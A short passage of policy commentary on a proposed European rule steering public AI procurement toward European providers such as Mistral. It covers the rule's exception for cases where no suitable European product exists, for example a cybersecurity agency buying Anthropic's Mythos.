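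Public bodies could still buy elsewhere if no suitable European product existed. This exception is sensible, but it means the rule would direct spending to Mistral mainly for work its models can already do, such as summarising documents for civil servants. A cybersecurity agency that needed Mythos could keep buying it from Anthropic for as long as the US government allowed the sale.
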